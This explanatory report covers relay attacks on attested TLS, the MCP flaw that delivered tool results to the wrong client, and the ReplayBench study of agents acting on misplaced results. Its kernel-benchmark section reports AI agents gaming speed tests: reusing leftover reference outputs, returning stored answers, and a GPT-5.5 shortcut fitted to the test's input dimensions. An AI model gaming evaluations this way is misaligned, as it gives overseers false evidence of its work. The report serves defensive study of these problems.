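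The test log for code that an agent later edited went out of date in the same way, but an overseer could detect this by rehashing the code. The hospital cannot inspect the server directly, so it has to ask for another report. If it keeps a connection open for eight hours and asks every ten minutes, an intruder's change could go unnoticed for about ten minutes.

A machine can also apply this rule to itself. RFC 9334 describes a watchdog timer, in a protected part of a device, that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh results about the device's health. Malware therefore can't prevent a restart by blocking those results.

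Sending repeated attestation reports over one TLS connection is awkward. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, explain that a TLS server can ask a client to authenticate again on an open connection, but that TLS defines no equivalent for re-authenticating the server. One workaround is to open a second connection, with a new report, before closing the first.

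### A fresh report from the wrong machine

Suppose Eve runs a server with altered software and can also reach an approved machine. The hospital connects to Eve's server and sends a nonce. Eve forwards the nonce to the approved machine, which signs a report, and she sends the report back to the hospital. The report has a valid signature, the right nonce and software on the approved list, but it describes a different machine from the one that will receive the patient records.

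This is a relay attack, and it resembles Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, in which Eve carried a fresh answer from one session into another. A shorter time limit helps little if Eve can forward messages quickly. The hospital needs evidence that the machine described in the report is the one at the other end of the connection.

The repair is to tie the report to the connection's keys. In attested TLS, the server signs the handshake, the opening exchange of a connection, with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The design by Sheffer and colleagues puts a value called a binder in the attestation report. In simplified form:

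base = F(hash of both sides' opening messages)

binder = F(base, hash of the server's public key)

F is a function that derives one value from others. Both sides put new random values in their opening messages, so the binder is different for every connection. The client computes the binder from the messages and key it has seen, and compares the result with the binder in the report.

If Eve gives the hospital her own public key, she needs a report whose binder contains that key, and the approved machine should refuse to sign that report because it does not hold the matching private key. If she gives the hospital the approved machine's public key instead, she cannot sign the handshake.

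The hardware may not make this check. In AMD's SEV-SNP, a technology for isolating virtual machines, the software inside the virtual machine supplies the binding value, and the firmware signs it without interpreting it. The software that requests the report must therefore be trustworthy too, and the verifier has to check its measurement.

A bound report still does not show who operates the machine, since any customer of the same manufacturer might run the same approved software. In February 2025, Sardar reported that an earlier attested-TLS draft, as applied to confidential computing, failed to authenticate the server even if attestation worked perfectly. Sheffer and colleagues recommend using attestation alongside ordinary certificates.

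### What happens if the key leaks

The repair depends on the server's private key staying inside the TEE. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads on isolated hardware. Cocos AI bound its attestation reports to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection itself, so an attacker who extracted the key could relay a report and pose as the genuine service. Extracting the key requires physical access to the server or an attack that leaks secrets from the processor. The vulnerability database OSV (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 but rates the attack as highly complex.

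In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem goes well beyond one product. They used ProVerif, an automatic protocol checker, to examine seven ways of binding a report sent during the handshake, including nonces, the server's public key and combinations of both. All seven failed against an attacker who could obtain the temporary key.

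Sardar and colleagues also argue that such a leak can happen without physical access, since a key can be predictable if it is generated from poor random numbers. Some AMD processors had a fault that returned insufficiently random values while signalling success. They acknowledge that this does not show that any particular attested-TLS system was compromised.

*Binding Properties for draft-fossati-seat-expat* (Sardar, 2026) distinguishes three ties between a report and a connection. The weakest is to the secret that the two sides first agree on, the next is to the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and the strongest is to the key that encrypts the application's data. That last key depends on messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake, so a report sent earlier in the handshake cannot include a value derived from it.

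The alternative is to send the report after the handshake. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to do this. Four of its six authors, Fossati, Reddy, Sheffer and Mihalcea, also wrote the competing proposal for attestation during the handshake, so the dispute is more about whether attestation during the handshake is safe than whether attestation afterwards works.

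Sheffer and colleagues maintain that their current binder resists relay as well as one that uses a value from the completed handshake. An eavesdropper can copy the public opening messages but lacks the temporary private keys needed to complete a connection. Sardar and colleagues reply that the binder contains no secret shared by the two sides, so it cannot prevent relay. Their list of seven mechanisms does not include this newer binder, and Sheffer and colleagues say their design still needs formal validation.

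Much of the disagreement seems to be about which failures a protocol should survive. Sheffer and colleagues rely on the platform to keep the key from leaking, while Sardar and colleagues assume that it might leak. *TEE Anchor* (2026) supports parts of both positions. It concludes that relay can defeat the stronger designs only if the server's private key or the key that signs the reports leaks, and predicts that attestation after the handshake would also prevent relay. To defend against physical attacks on TEEs, it proposes having a trustworthy organization vouch that the machine is on premises where such attacks are infeasible.

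With attestation during the handshake, the client knows the server's state before it sends any data, and application code does not have to change. With attestation afterwards, the application has to hold back sensitive data until the report passes. But long connections need repeated reports after the handshake anyway, so Sardar and colleagues see little reason to build and maintain both methods.

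Neither side disputes that a fresh report must also be tied to the connection. The charter of the IETF group writing a standard, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires both that tie and freshness for each connection. Freshness is difficult to guarantee with a report made before the handshake. Sardar (2025) found that one such design did not guarantee it, whereas a design that attests during the handshake did.

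There is little doubt that existing products had flaws. Sardar and colleagues first reported the relay problem to a vendor in October 2025. The earlier attested-TLS draft was withdrawn in July 2026, and in September the software maker Privasys moved two of its components to attestation after the handshake. Some of the flaws were in how attestation reports were checked rather than in the design. Cocos AI disclosed in August that its software could accept reports from AMD machines with the binding field left empty, which defeats any binder.

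According to Sardar and colleagues, Meta's AI and Edgeless Systems' Contrast remained vulnerable in September 2026. Their own analysis used no data from any real system, so it does not show that anyone has carried out such an attack. They also caution that a valid attestation report does not prove that an AI agent is under control. The report can describe the agent's technical state, but whoever relies on it still needs to know whether the agent's permissions suit the task and whether a person can intervene.

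## GPU kernel benchmarks: stored answers presented as fast computation

AI agents have written programs that pass speed benchmarks without doing the calculation while the clock is running. Remote attestation can show which program a machine has loaded, but a speed benchmark has to show that the program did its calculation during the timed run.

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Kernels carry out the basic operations of AI models, such as multiplying matrices, so faster kernels make models cheaper to run. Few people can write good kernels, so researchers have turned to AI agents to write them. Most of this work uses CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, and the aim is to write kernels that run faster than those in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

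The standard test is KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs for an agent to speed up. A grader runs the PyTorch version, called the reference, and the agent's kernel on the same random input and compares their outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. It then times the kernel over many runs and takes the average. If PyTorch takes 6 milliseconds and the kernel takes 2, the speedup is 6 / 2 = 3×.

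An agent claims that its kernel is correct and faster, and supports this with matching output and a measured time. Both can be accurate while the claim is false. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, a competitor describes an entry that was supposed to perform a demanding matrix calculation. The program did the calculation before the timer started, then returned the saved answer during the timed run. It took 1.203 milliseconds, compared with 29.932 for the competitor's best version that saved nothing. The answer passed every numerical check, and the timing was accurate. The entry briefly led the competition before it was removed.

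### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models translate PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels and then improve them over many rounds. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim of speedups as high as 10–100×, but the paper *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speedup of only 1.52× on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch.

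Readers who tested the kernels soon found problems. According to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a news report reposted by Kowatek, one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given wildly different results, and said this should have made the company stop and think.

Within days, Sakana admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", as quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), which had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In a longer copy of the statement, in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana apologizes, promises to revise the paper, and thanks main_horse, an X user who had tested the kernels.

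Sakana's statement does not specify what was in the memory. The company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), discusses many loopholes in KernelBench but does not describe this one.

Two other first-hand sources describe a fault that would fit. When a program finishes with a block of GPU memory, PyTorch may give the same block to the next program without clearing it. If the reference has just run, its answer may still be there, and a kernel that does nothing can appear to have produced it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's creators, lists this among the common tricks they have seen, and thanks Sakana among the teams that helped expose the benchmark's weaknesses. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published six days before Sakana's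 announcement, researchers at the evaluation organization METR discarded one suspiciously fast result because they believed it came from leftover memory.

Reuse of the reference's answer is therefore a likely explanation, but no first-hand account confirms it for Sakana's kernels. If it is right, the answer was genuine, only moments old and correct for the input, but the reference computed it rather than the kernel, which makes this a case of misbinding. A new random input would not have helped, because the grader would have computed the new answer too and left it in memory where the kernel could read it. Running the agent's kernel before the reference, or wiping the memory between the two runs, would have prevented the reuse.

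Some of Sakana's other large speedups came from flawed benchmark tasks, not stored answers. The February paper highlighted gains of at least 50× on multiplication by a diagonal matrix and on certain three-dimensional convolutions, an operation common in image processing. In September, Lange and colleagues classed tasks of both kinds as compromised. In the matrix task, the PyTorch version did far more work than necessary. In the convolution task, a late step always produced 1, so a kernel could write that value without computing it. When Lange and colleagues excluded all compromised tasks, the average speedup of their newer system fell from 3.13× to 1.49×.

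The largest speedup that Sakana advertised was for instance normalization. Lange and colleagues' web page for the project's archive of about 30,000 kernels gives it as 381×. Instance normalization is not on the September list, so a badly designed task does not seem to explain the speedup. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive for a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel marked as correct, and if they judged that it gamed the test, they moved on to the next fastest.

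### Answers filed under the wrong input

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. The reward was the measured speedup. Some of the code the model wrote during training saved each result under the memory address of the input. If a later input arrived at the same address, the code returned the saved result without calculating anything.

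The code looked up stored answers by the input's memory address, which doesn't identify the data stored there. When a new input was at the same address as an earlier one, the code returned the earlier input's answer. The grader should have rejected these old answers, since a different input normally has a different answer, but Li and colleagues found that a few were close enough to pass.

A kernel can pass a benchmark with a stored answer when the task's output hardly depends on its input. For example, the average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is very close to 0.5. Two such averages usually differ by less than 0.001, so a grader that tolerates an error of that size will usually accept an average stored from an earlier run, even though the numbers have changed.

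Li and colleagues do not report how many cases involved caching, but they found that 82 of the 250 generated programs used a different trick, moving work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer did not cover. They changed the timer to wait for all the work to finish. They also tested each program on 1,000 random inputs, up from five in earlier research, and limited how much reward a single unusually good result could earn. When the reward jumped, a second model inspected the code and compared it with the three most similar known tricks.

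### A fresh input as a nonce

A random input serves the same purpose in a benchmark as Bob's nonce in the Needham–Schroeder protocol. Suppose a kernel adds up a list of numbers, and the grader checks that it returns 17 for 3, 5 and 9. If the timed run uses the same list, the kernel can return a saved 17 without adding the numbers again. If the grader instead draws 4, 1 and 6 at random, the correct answer is 11, and a kernel that returns 17 fails.

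Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) built this idea into *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 problems. They had seen agents write kernels that calculated an answer during the correctness check, saved it, and only copied it during the timed runs. Three of their countermeasures deal with what earlier runs leave behind.

The grader checks each kernel several times on newly randomized inputs, so a kernel that computes an answer once and then keeps returning it will be wrong on the next input.

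Before each timed run, the grader also fills a 256 MB block of GPU memory with zeros. A GPU keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the L2 cache. If a kernel runs fifty times on the same data, the later runs can read from this cache and look faster than they would in normal use. Writing the zeros pushes the old data out of the cache, which makes the timing fairer. However, it does not delete an answer that a kernel has saved elsewhere in the GPU's main memory, so the kernel can still fetch that answer, though more slowly.

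The third measure targets kernels that, like those in CUDA-L1, identify an input by its address. Before every run, the grader copies the input and shifts the copy by 256 bytes, so a kernel that looks up the new address finds no saved result and has to do the calculation.

These defences protect the correctness check better than the timing. The copied inputs have new addresses but contain the same numbers, so a kernel that identifies inputs by their values could still return a saved answer. Lin and colleagues rely on a language model to spot such code before it runs, and a person reviews any kernel that might become a new baseline. A stricter grader would draw new numbers for every timed run and check every output. That would require much more computation, because the benchmark times each kernel 150 times and each new input would need its own reference answer.

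When Lin and colleagues ran their own team of agents on the problems, their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. Of these, 67 (1.6% of all submissions) reused saved outputs. The most common trick, with 259 cases, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required. These figures count only what the checks caught from one set of agents, so they are a poor estimate of how often agents in general reuse saved outputs.

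Some stored answers can be detected because they are returned faster than the hardware could compute them. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on an NVIDIA H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so it needs at least 137 billion / 990 trillion = 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel's measured time is shorter, it did not do the full calculation while the clock was running. A time above the limit doesn't show that the kernel did the calculation, since it can also return a saved answer slowly.

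Random inputs also can't expose a stored answer when the correct answer is the same for every input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed three KernelBench problems whose answer is always zero. An agent that notices this can skip the computation and return zeros, which gives a speedup of 30× to 200×.

A grader can also look for evidence that the kernel ran at all. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, awards no points for speed unless the grader can attribute a correct answer to the agent's own kernel running on the chip. Under this rule, a kernel that does nothing and returns the reference's output would earn no speed points. The benchmark also forbids saved outputs and runs each task in a new process, so that data left in one program's memory can't help the next.

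### A 374× speedup with no stored answer

The largest speedup Zhang and colleagues measured was 374×, for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. KernelBench tested it only on numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had exactly the dimensions used in the test. If so, the program returned the input unchanged, which was correct because no number was negative. For any other dimensions, it ran a proper ReLU kernel.

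The program exploits what the agent knew about the questions, like a student who learns that every answer in an exam is "true". This is not a replay, because the program had saved nothing from an earlier run. New inputs expose the shortcut too, but only if they keep the same dimensions and the numbers are drawn differently. The shortcut would be right for every new list of numbers between 0 and 1, and if the dimensions changed, the program would switch to its proper kernel.

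Zhang and colleagues caught it by keeping the input's dimensions and reversing the sign of every number. They ran each kernel on the original input, on the same numbers multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on their negatives. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models they tested produced a kernel that passed the standard test and failed one of these. Some of those failures were honest mistakes, such as formulas that lose accuracy with large numbers.

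The four transformations are fixed, so a future model could learn to expect them. Protocol designers face the same problem with predictable nonces, which let an attacker collect the answer in advance. Although a new question is enough to expose a replay, exposing a shortcut like this one takes a question that the shortcut's author did not plan for.

### Accident, selection or intent

A stored answer can reach a grader without anyone planning it. A buggy kernel may write no output and happen to pick up the reference's answer, which could be all that happened in METR's case. Automated search can then make the bug common. In each round, Sakana's system showed its language models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, as examples to improve on. A kernel that passed the check while doing nothing would have ranked as the best example because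 of its very fast time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it rewards a fast result whether the speed comes from skill or from a fault in the grader.

Code that saves an answer during the check and copies it during the timed runs is harder to explain as an accident, since somebody has to write both steps. But one of the cases that Lin and colleagues describe as particularly sophisticated could be a mistake. The agent used a standard feature that records a series of GPU operations so that the program can repeat them quickly. The first pass did the calculation and left the right answer in the output memory, but the recording missed the kernel's work, so the timed repeats did nothing. This happened because the agent's code had not passed on one setting, which a human programmer might also forget.

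Zhang and colleagues argue that the ReLU shortcut was deliberate. The dimensions in the program match the test exactly, and the proper kernel beside it shows that GPT-5.5 could write one. This is good evidence that the model fitted its code to the test, but weaker evidence that it understood this to be cheating. The prompt had included the test's dimensions and the range of its numbers, and programmers often write kernels for one input size, which the researchers accept as legitimate. The model might have taken the stated inputs as the only ones that mattered. That reading is generous, because a ReLU that ignores negative numbers has no purpose.

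Withholding the test inputs seems to help, whatever the motive for the shortcuts. After their automatic checks, Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and confirmed four more shortcuts by hand. When they asked for new kernels with a prompt that left out the test inputs, none of the four shortcuts still worked.

An explicit ban on saving answers would make intent easier to judge, because a model that broke it would at least be disobeying. The training prompt for CUDA-L1 contains such a rule, but Li and colleagues do not say whether they added it before or after they discovered the caching. The US standards agency NIST also raises the possibility that models may have learned to exploit graders during their training. A model could then repeat the trick in a new test without working it out again.

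### When saving work is legitimate

Good programs often save and reuse work. PyTorch's compiler, which Li and colleagues use as one of their baselines, translates a program once and reuses the translation for later inputs. The GPU still does the calculation for every new input.

Preparing fixed data in advance is usually acceptable too. For one KernelBench task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a program that rearranged a neural network's weights (the numbers learned in training) before the first input arrived. The weights are the same for every input, so the preparation stays valid. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a poor optimization rather than a trick, because the result ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed. A saved item cannot be a stored answer to an input if the program could have made the item before the grader chose that input.

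Researchers disagree about some shortcuts that involve no saved data. Li and colleagues present a 64× speedup on multiplication by a diagonal matrix as a success for CUDA-L1. Their model replaced the PyTorch program's full matrix multiplication with one multiplication per number, which is all the task requires. Lange and colleagues excluded this task because they considered it compromised. The faster program is correct for every input, so it would help anyone using the slow version. The dispute is over whether beating such an inefficient program is strong evidence of an agent's skill at writing kernels.

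Even storing answers can be sensible outside a benchmark. A service that often receives identical requests can save money by returning the previous result. To do this safely, it has to match the full content of the request and anything else that affects the answer, for instance by comparing hashes. Matching only the address where the request is stored is not enough. The owner can then truthfully claim that the service avoids repeated work, but not that the calculation has become faster.

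## The MCP software flaw that sent tool results to the wrong client

In February 2026, the maintainers of an official software kit for connecting AI agents to tools disclosed that it could deliver one agent's tool result to another agent. The kit tracked unanswered requests by number, and two agents could use the same number at once. The CUDA-L1 kernels had failed in a similar way, because they looked up stored answers by a memory address that two different inputs could share.

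### How MCP matches a reply to a request

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to "tools, data, and services" (Jones, 2026, *MCP Is Growing Up*). A company that wants agents to look up its invoices can write one MCP server, and any agent that supports MCP can use it. Software on the agent's side, called the client, sends a request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

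A client may have several requests open at once, and a quick tool can finish before a slow one that started earlier, so the order of the replies doesn't show which request each one answers. Every request therefore has an identifier (ID). The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), forbids a client to reuse an ID within a session and requires each reply to repeat the ID of its request. If an agent asks about an invoice in request 4 and the weather in request 5, a reply labelled 5 is about the weather, even if it arrives first.

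These rules allow two clients to use the same ID. The client software in MCP's kits numbers its requests in order from 0, so every client's fifth request has the ID 4. The June 2025 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), kept the rule that an ID need only be new within its own session.

### Two clients waiting for reply 4

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25536 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. OSV's database entry, *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), gives its publication date as 4 February 2026 and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of MCP's software development kit for the TypeScript programming language as affected. The MCP project's advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), describes two separate faults.

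One flaw was in the transport object, the part of a server program that receives requests and sends replies. It kept a table matching each open request ID to the connection on which to send the reply. This worked with one client, but the table could hold only one connection per ID even when a developer used the same transport object for several clients.

Suppose Ann's and Bob's agents work for different companies and use the same invoice server. Each agent has already sent four requests, numbered 0 to 3.

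| Event | Connection listed for ID 4 |
|---|---|
| Ann's client sends request 4: is invoice 310 paid? | Ann's |
| Bob's client sends request 4: is invoice 872 paid? | Bob's |
| The tool finishes Ann's request first, with the result "paid" | Bob's |
| The server sends "paid", labelled 4, to Bob | Bob's |

Bob's client is waiting for a reply labelled 4, so it accepts this one. Ann's client gets no reply, because Bob's request has overwritten her entry in the table.

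The server used only the ID number to match replies to requests in a table shared by all clients, but each number was unique only among requests from the same client. The server could have told the requests apart by using the client and number together, since (Ann, 4) and (Bob, 4) are different pairs.

Two requests collide only if both are open at the same time, but collisions are not necessarily rare on a busy server. If 20 clients each have one open request with a random ID from 0 to 99, there is an 87% chance that at least two IDs match. Real IDs are likely to match more often, because every client starts counting from 0. Long random IDs would almost never match, but the specification allows clients to count, so the server's code should not have depended on random IDs.

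GitHub's advisory says the problem was most common in stateless deployments, where the server does not keep a session for each client. Model Context Protocol's *Stateless and stateful mode*, a guide to the C# version of the kit, recommends stateless mode for most servers because sessions take up memory and complicate deployment. The transport object kept its table of open requests even with sessions turned off, so results could still be mixed up, although a developer might reasonably have thought they couldn't be.

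### Messages sent while a tool is running

The other fault was in the server object, which runs the tools. It stored a reference to a single transport object, and each new connection overwrote it. If Ann started a long job and Bob then connected, progress reports on Ann's job went to Bob's transport. They reached Bob if he had an open request with the same ID as Ann's, and otherwise caused an error. Notifications that belonged to no request needed no matching ID, so they went to whichever client had connected last.

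The same fault affected elicitation, in which a server asks the user for information during a tool call. A server might use it to ask for approval, so Bob could see a request to approve an action in Ann's task. The advisory does not discuss whether the server would accept Bob's answer as Ann's.

The advisory is not quite consistent about final tool results. It describes sharing a server object between clients as safe if each request has its own transport and the tools return only final results. Elsewhere it explains that a final result can also go to the wrong client if the request arrives after another client's connection has overwritten the reference.

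Developers had noticed the underlying behaviour much earlier. By March 2025, chazcb had asked the project in *Multiple clients to the same SSE connection?* whether a server was meant to have only one client, since each new connection replaced the last. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / modelcontextprotocol/typescript-sdk issues and pull requests* shows that a report titled "serious bug: user A's notification was sent to user B" was still open in July, about three months after a user filed it.

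In version 1.26.0, a server object raises an error if a developer connects it to a second transport while the first is still attached, and a stateless transport raises one if it receives a second request. The new version also stops a running tool from sending further messages once its connection has closed. Developers have to create a new server object and transport for each request, or for each session if they use sessions. Servers that already did this were never affected, and neither were servers with only one client. The advisory reports no tests of the fix.

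### Why a data leak is also a failure of evidence

The flaw scores 7.1 out of 10 on a standard formula, which counts as high severity. OSV lists the ratings behind the score as high impact on confidentiality, low impact on integrity and none on availability. These ratings mainly reflect the leak, in which Bob sees Ann's data. That emphasis is sensible for a general-purpose kit, because the leak happens as soon as the reply reaches Bob, whereas any further damage depends on what his software does with it.

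Bob's agent, however, asked about invoice 872 and received the false answer "paid", so it might release goods that nobody has paid for. The reply came from the invoice server, and nobody altered it. Encrypting the connection would not have helped, because the server put the reply on the wrong connection before encrypting it.

In the scoring formula, "integrity" covers whether information can be trusted as well as whether it has been altered, so the low integrity rating could account for some of Bob's problem. If the raters had judged the impact on integrity to be high as well, the formula would have given 8.1.

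The flaw also affects Ann's agent, even though the formula counts no loss of availability. If she asked to pay a supplier, the confirmation may have gone to Bob, so her agent could pay again.

An overseer reading the log of Bob's agent would see request 4 followed by reply 4, as expected. Checking the reply's form would catch a weather forecast sent in reply to a question about an invoice, but not an answer about the wrong invoice. If the server had replied "invoice 310: paid", a program could have compared that number with the one requested and rejected the result. Lowe's repair to the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol similarly added to the reply a name that the recipient could check.

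Leaving this comparison to the model would be unwise, because Zhi and colleagues found that most of the models they tested often act on a genuine result from another task. They cite CVE-2026-25536 as early evidence that such mix-ups can happen in real software. Neither they nor the advisory reports a case in which the flaw led an agent to a wrong decision.

There is no sign of deliberate misuse either. OpenCVE (2026) records an assessment from 5 February, the day after publication, that lists exploitation as "none". This is weak evidence against accidental mix-ups, because a server could have sent replies to the wrong clients without being attacked, and the clients' logs would have looked normal.

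### ChatGPT in March 2023

An earlier fault in ChatGPT showed how a system can accept a misplaced reply as valid. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took the service offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the problem to redis-py, a library that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch user information from a cache.

The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. On each connection, requests went into one queue and replies came out of another, so replies were matched to requests only by their order. Suppose a server requests Ann's details, then cancels after sending the request but before reading the reply. The reply stays in the connection, and the server may receive it when it next uses that connection to request Bob's details.

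This usually caused an error, because the leftover data was a different type from what the server expected. When the type happened to match, the server accepted the data as valid. A change that OpenAI made at 1 a.m. that day sharply increased the number of cancelled requests, which created more chances for this to happen.

The fault may also have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed very few people's data had reached someone else, because the recipient would have had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours.

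OpenAI fixed the library, said it had tested the fix extensively, and added a check that cached data match the user requesting them. Such a check can catch a misplaced record whatever the cause, as long as the record identifies the user it belongs to. The guards in MCP's kit are narrower because they block particular ways of sharing objects and do not examine the replies.

The people in this case saw other people's data. OpenAI does not describe any model or agent acting on the wrong data.

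### Shared agents in LangGraph

In March 2026, a user of LangGraph.js reported a mix-up inside the agent software. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain for building agents. It saves an agent's state in checkpoints under a thread ID, which normally identifies one conversation. According to a reply to Hanus in *Does the Postgres Checkpointer Serialize Concurrent FastAPI Requests?*, the software needs this ID both to save the state and to retrieve it.

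The report, issue 2040 in the project's list, concerns checkpoint data crossing between threads when one agent object serves several at once. Zhi and colleagues describe it as a production report in which the contamination affected later tool calls. This problem affects an agent's decisions more directly than anything in the MCP advisory, since an agent's saved state shapes what it does next. But Zhi and colleagues give it only one sentence, and don't explain the cause or say whether any of the affected calls did harm.

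A similar report for the Python version of LangGraph, *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams*, describes how text generated in one run could appear in the output of another when both used the same agent object. The user who filed it supplied a script to reproduce the fault and warned that it might take several attempts because the result depends on timing. A developer who tests with one user at a time would probably never see the fault.

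A reply in *Is a LangGraph compiled graph thread-safe / advised for concurrent use?*, a 2024 discussion of the Python version, said this kind of sharing was "entirely safe". The later reports suggest that giving every conversation its own ID is not enough if the conversations pass through a shared object that can mix them up. They do not show that the design was unsound, since a bug in one feature could explain each of them.

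### MCP without sessions

On 28 July 2026, MCP removed sessions from the protocol. According to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an operator can now spread requests across many machines without sending each client back to the same one.

The specification now relies less on IDs to get a reply to the right client. Over the web, a client sends each message as its own web request, and the server replies in the response to that request. A request's ID only has to differ from the IDs of the same client's other unanswered requests. Servers can also no longer initiate requests. If a server needs a user's input, it asks for it in the result it returns, and the client repeats its original request with the answer included. These rules remove the need for the stored reference that misdirected questions in the old kit, although a badly written server could still mix up its clients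 internally.

The list of changes, Model Context Protocol (2026), also requires the client to send a request again with a new ID if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. A payment tool then needs a separate order number to avoid paying twice, as with repeated requests in TLS.

When information has to last from one request to the next, such as a half-finished order, the server creates a handle that the agent passes back as an ordinary argument in its tool calls. An overseer can then see from the agent's log which order each call referred to, which was not possible with a session ID in the connection's headers. However, a handle does not prove who is using it. Clients normally also give their name with each request, but according to the current Model Context Protocol text, nobody verifies these names and they should not be relied on for security decisions.

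## ReplayBench: how agents act on genuine results from another task

The MCP advisory explains how a tool result could reach the wrong client, but not what an agent would do with it. In October 2026, Zhi and colleagues published ReplayBench, a benchmark that tests this. It takes a genuine tool result from one task, delivers it unchanged in another, and checks whether the agent then does something wrong. On average, the agents did so in 65% of trials, ranging from 2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

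The main example in ReplayBench involves two shop orders. In task A, an agent looks up the status of order 1837. The goal of task B, a separate task, is to cancel order 2941, but the agent receives the status of order 1837 from task A. It treats this result as evidence for task B and cancels order 1837, which nobody asked to cancel, while order 2941 remains active.

### When a result belongs to a context

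Zhi and colleagues define misbinding as a relation between a result and a context. An agent calls a tool f with arguments x and gets the result r = f(x). The context C₁ in which this happens covers the task, the state of the outside world and the point the agent has reached in its work. B(r, C) is 1 if the result r belongs to the context C, and 0 if it does not. A result normally belongs to the context that produced it:

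B(r, C₁) = 1

Misbinding occurs when an agent uses the same result in another context, C₂, to which it does not belong:

B(r, C₂) = 0

In the example, f is the status lookup, x is 1837, C₁ is task A and C₂ is task B. The result is identical in both tasks, so nobody can find the error by examining the result alone.

The definition does not include a method for calculating B. In the benchmark, each case comes with a rule for what counts as a wrong outcome. A working system has no such rule, so it needs a test it can run instead. The three defences in the study are candidates for that test.

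The researchers assume that an attacker or a faulty component can move a result into the wrong context but cannot alter it. They also assume that the attacker cannot bypass the checks on an agent's actions or directly change anything in the outside world. Any wrong action is therefore one the agent chose after reading an accurate record.

### Four kinds of replay

The benchmark separates four ways a genuine result can mislead. The examples here follow the study's file-sharing tests, in which an agent may share a report only after a tool confirms that the report is approved.

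| Type | What the agent wrongly assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task | The result is about this task | The approval for report-north arrives in a task about report-south |
| Stale context | Conditions have not changed since the tool ran | Someone has revoked the approval for report-north |
| Duplicate effect | The action has not happened yet | The agent has already shared report-north, and the approval arrives again |
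| Wrong order | The earlier steps are still in force | The approval for report-north arrives after a cancellation |

A test log for code that has since changed would be a stale-context replay. In a wrong-task replay, the agent could notice that the names differ, but the other types lack this clue because the approval is for the right report.

Each case has a source run and a target run. In the source run, an agent calls a tool and gets a real result. The benchmark stores this result and later delivers it to the target run by one of three routes: a database that software reads when recovering from a fault, a message queue, or a saved session that the agent resumes. In the email and file-sharing scenarios, agents using GPT-5.5 made errors in 70% to 100% of trials, whichever route the result took.

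Zhi and colleagues built these routes themselves and do not claim that any agent framework has a fault that would cause such a replay. All their error rates therefore describe what happens after a misplaced result has arrived. The study does not address how often results are misplaced in real systems.

### From delivery to damage

A misplaced result need not do any harm. The agent may ignore it, or other software may block what the agent tries to do. The benchmark therefore records four stages:

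1. Delivery: the misplaced result reaches the model.
2. Wrong action: the model requests an action that breaks the rule for that case.
3. Acceptance: the software that carries out actions allows it.
4. Final-state error: the action leaves the test environment in a wrong state.

Each rate is a share of all valid trials. If the result arrives in all ten trials, the model requests a wrong action in eight, and the software accepts and carries out all eight, the rates are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. A separate program determines the last rate by reloading the saved state, so it does not depend on the agent's own report.

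Without defences, nearly every replayed result reached the model, and the software accepted nearly every wrong action, so the outcome depended on the second stage, where the model decides what to do.

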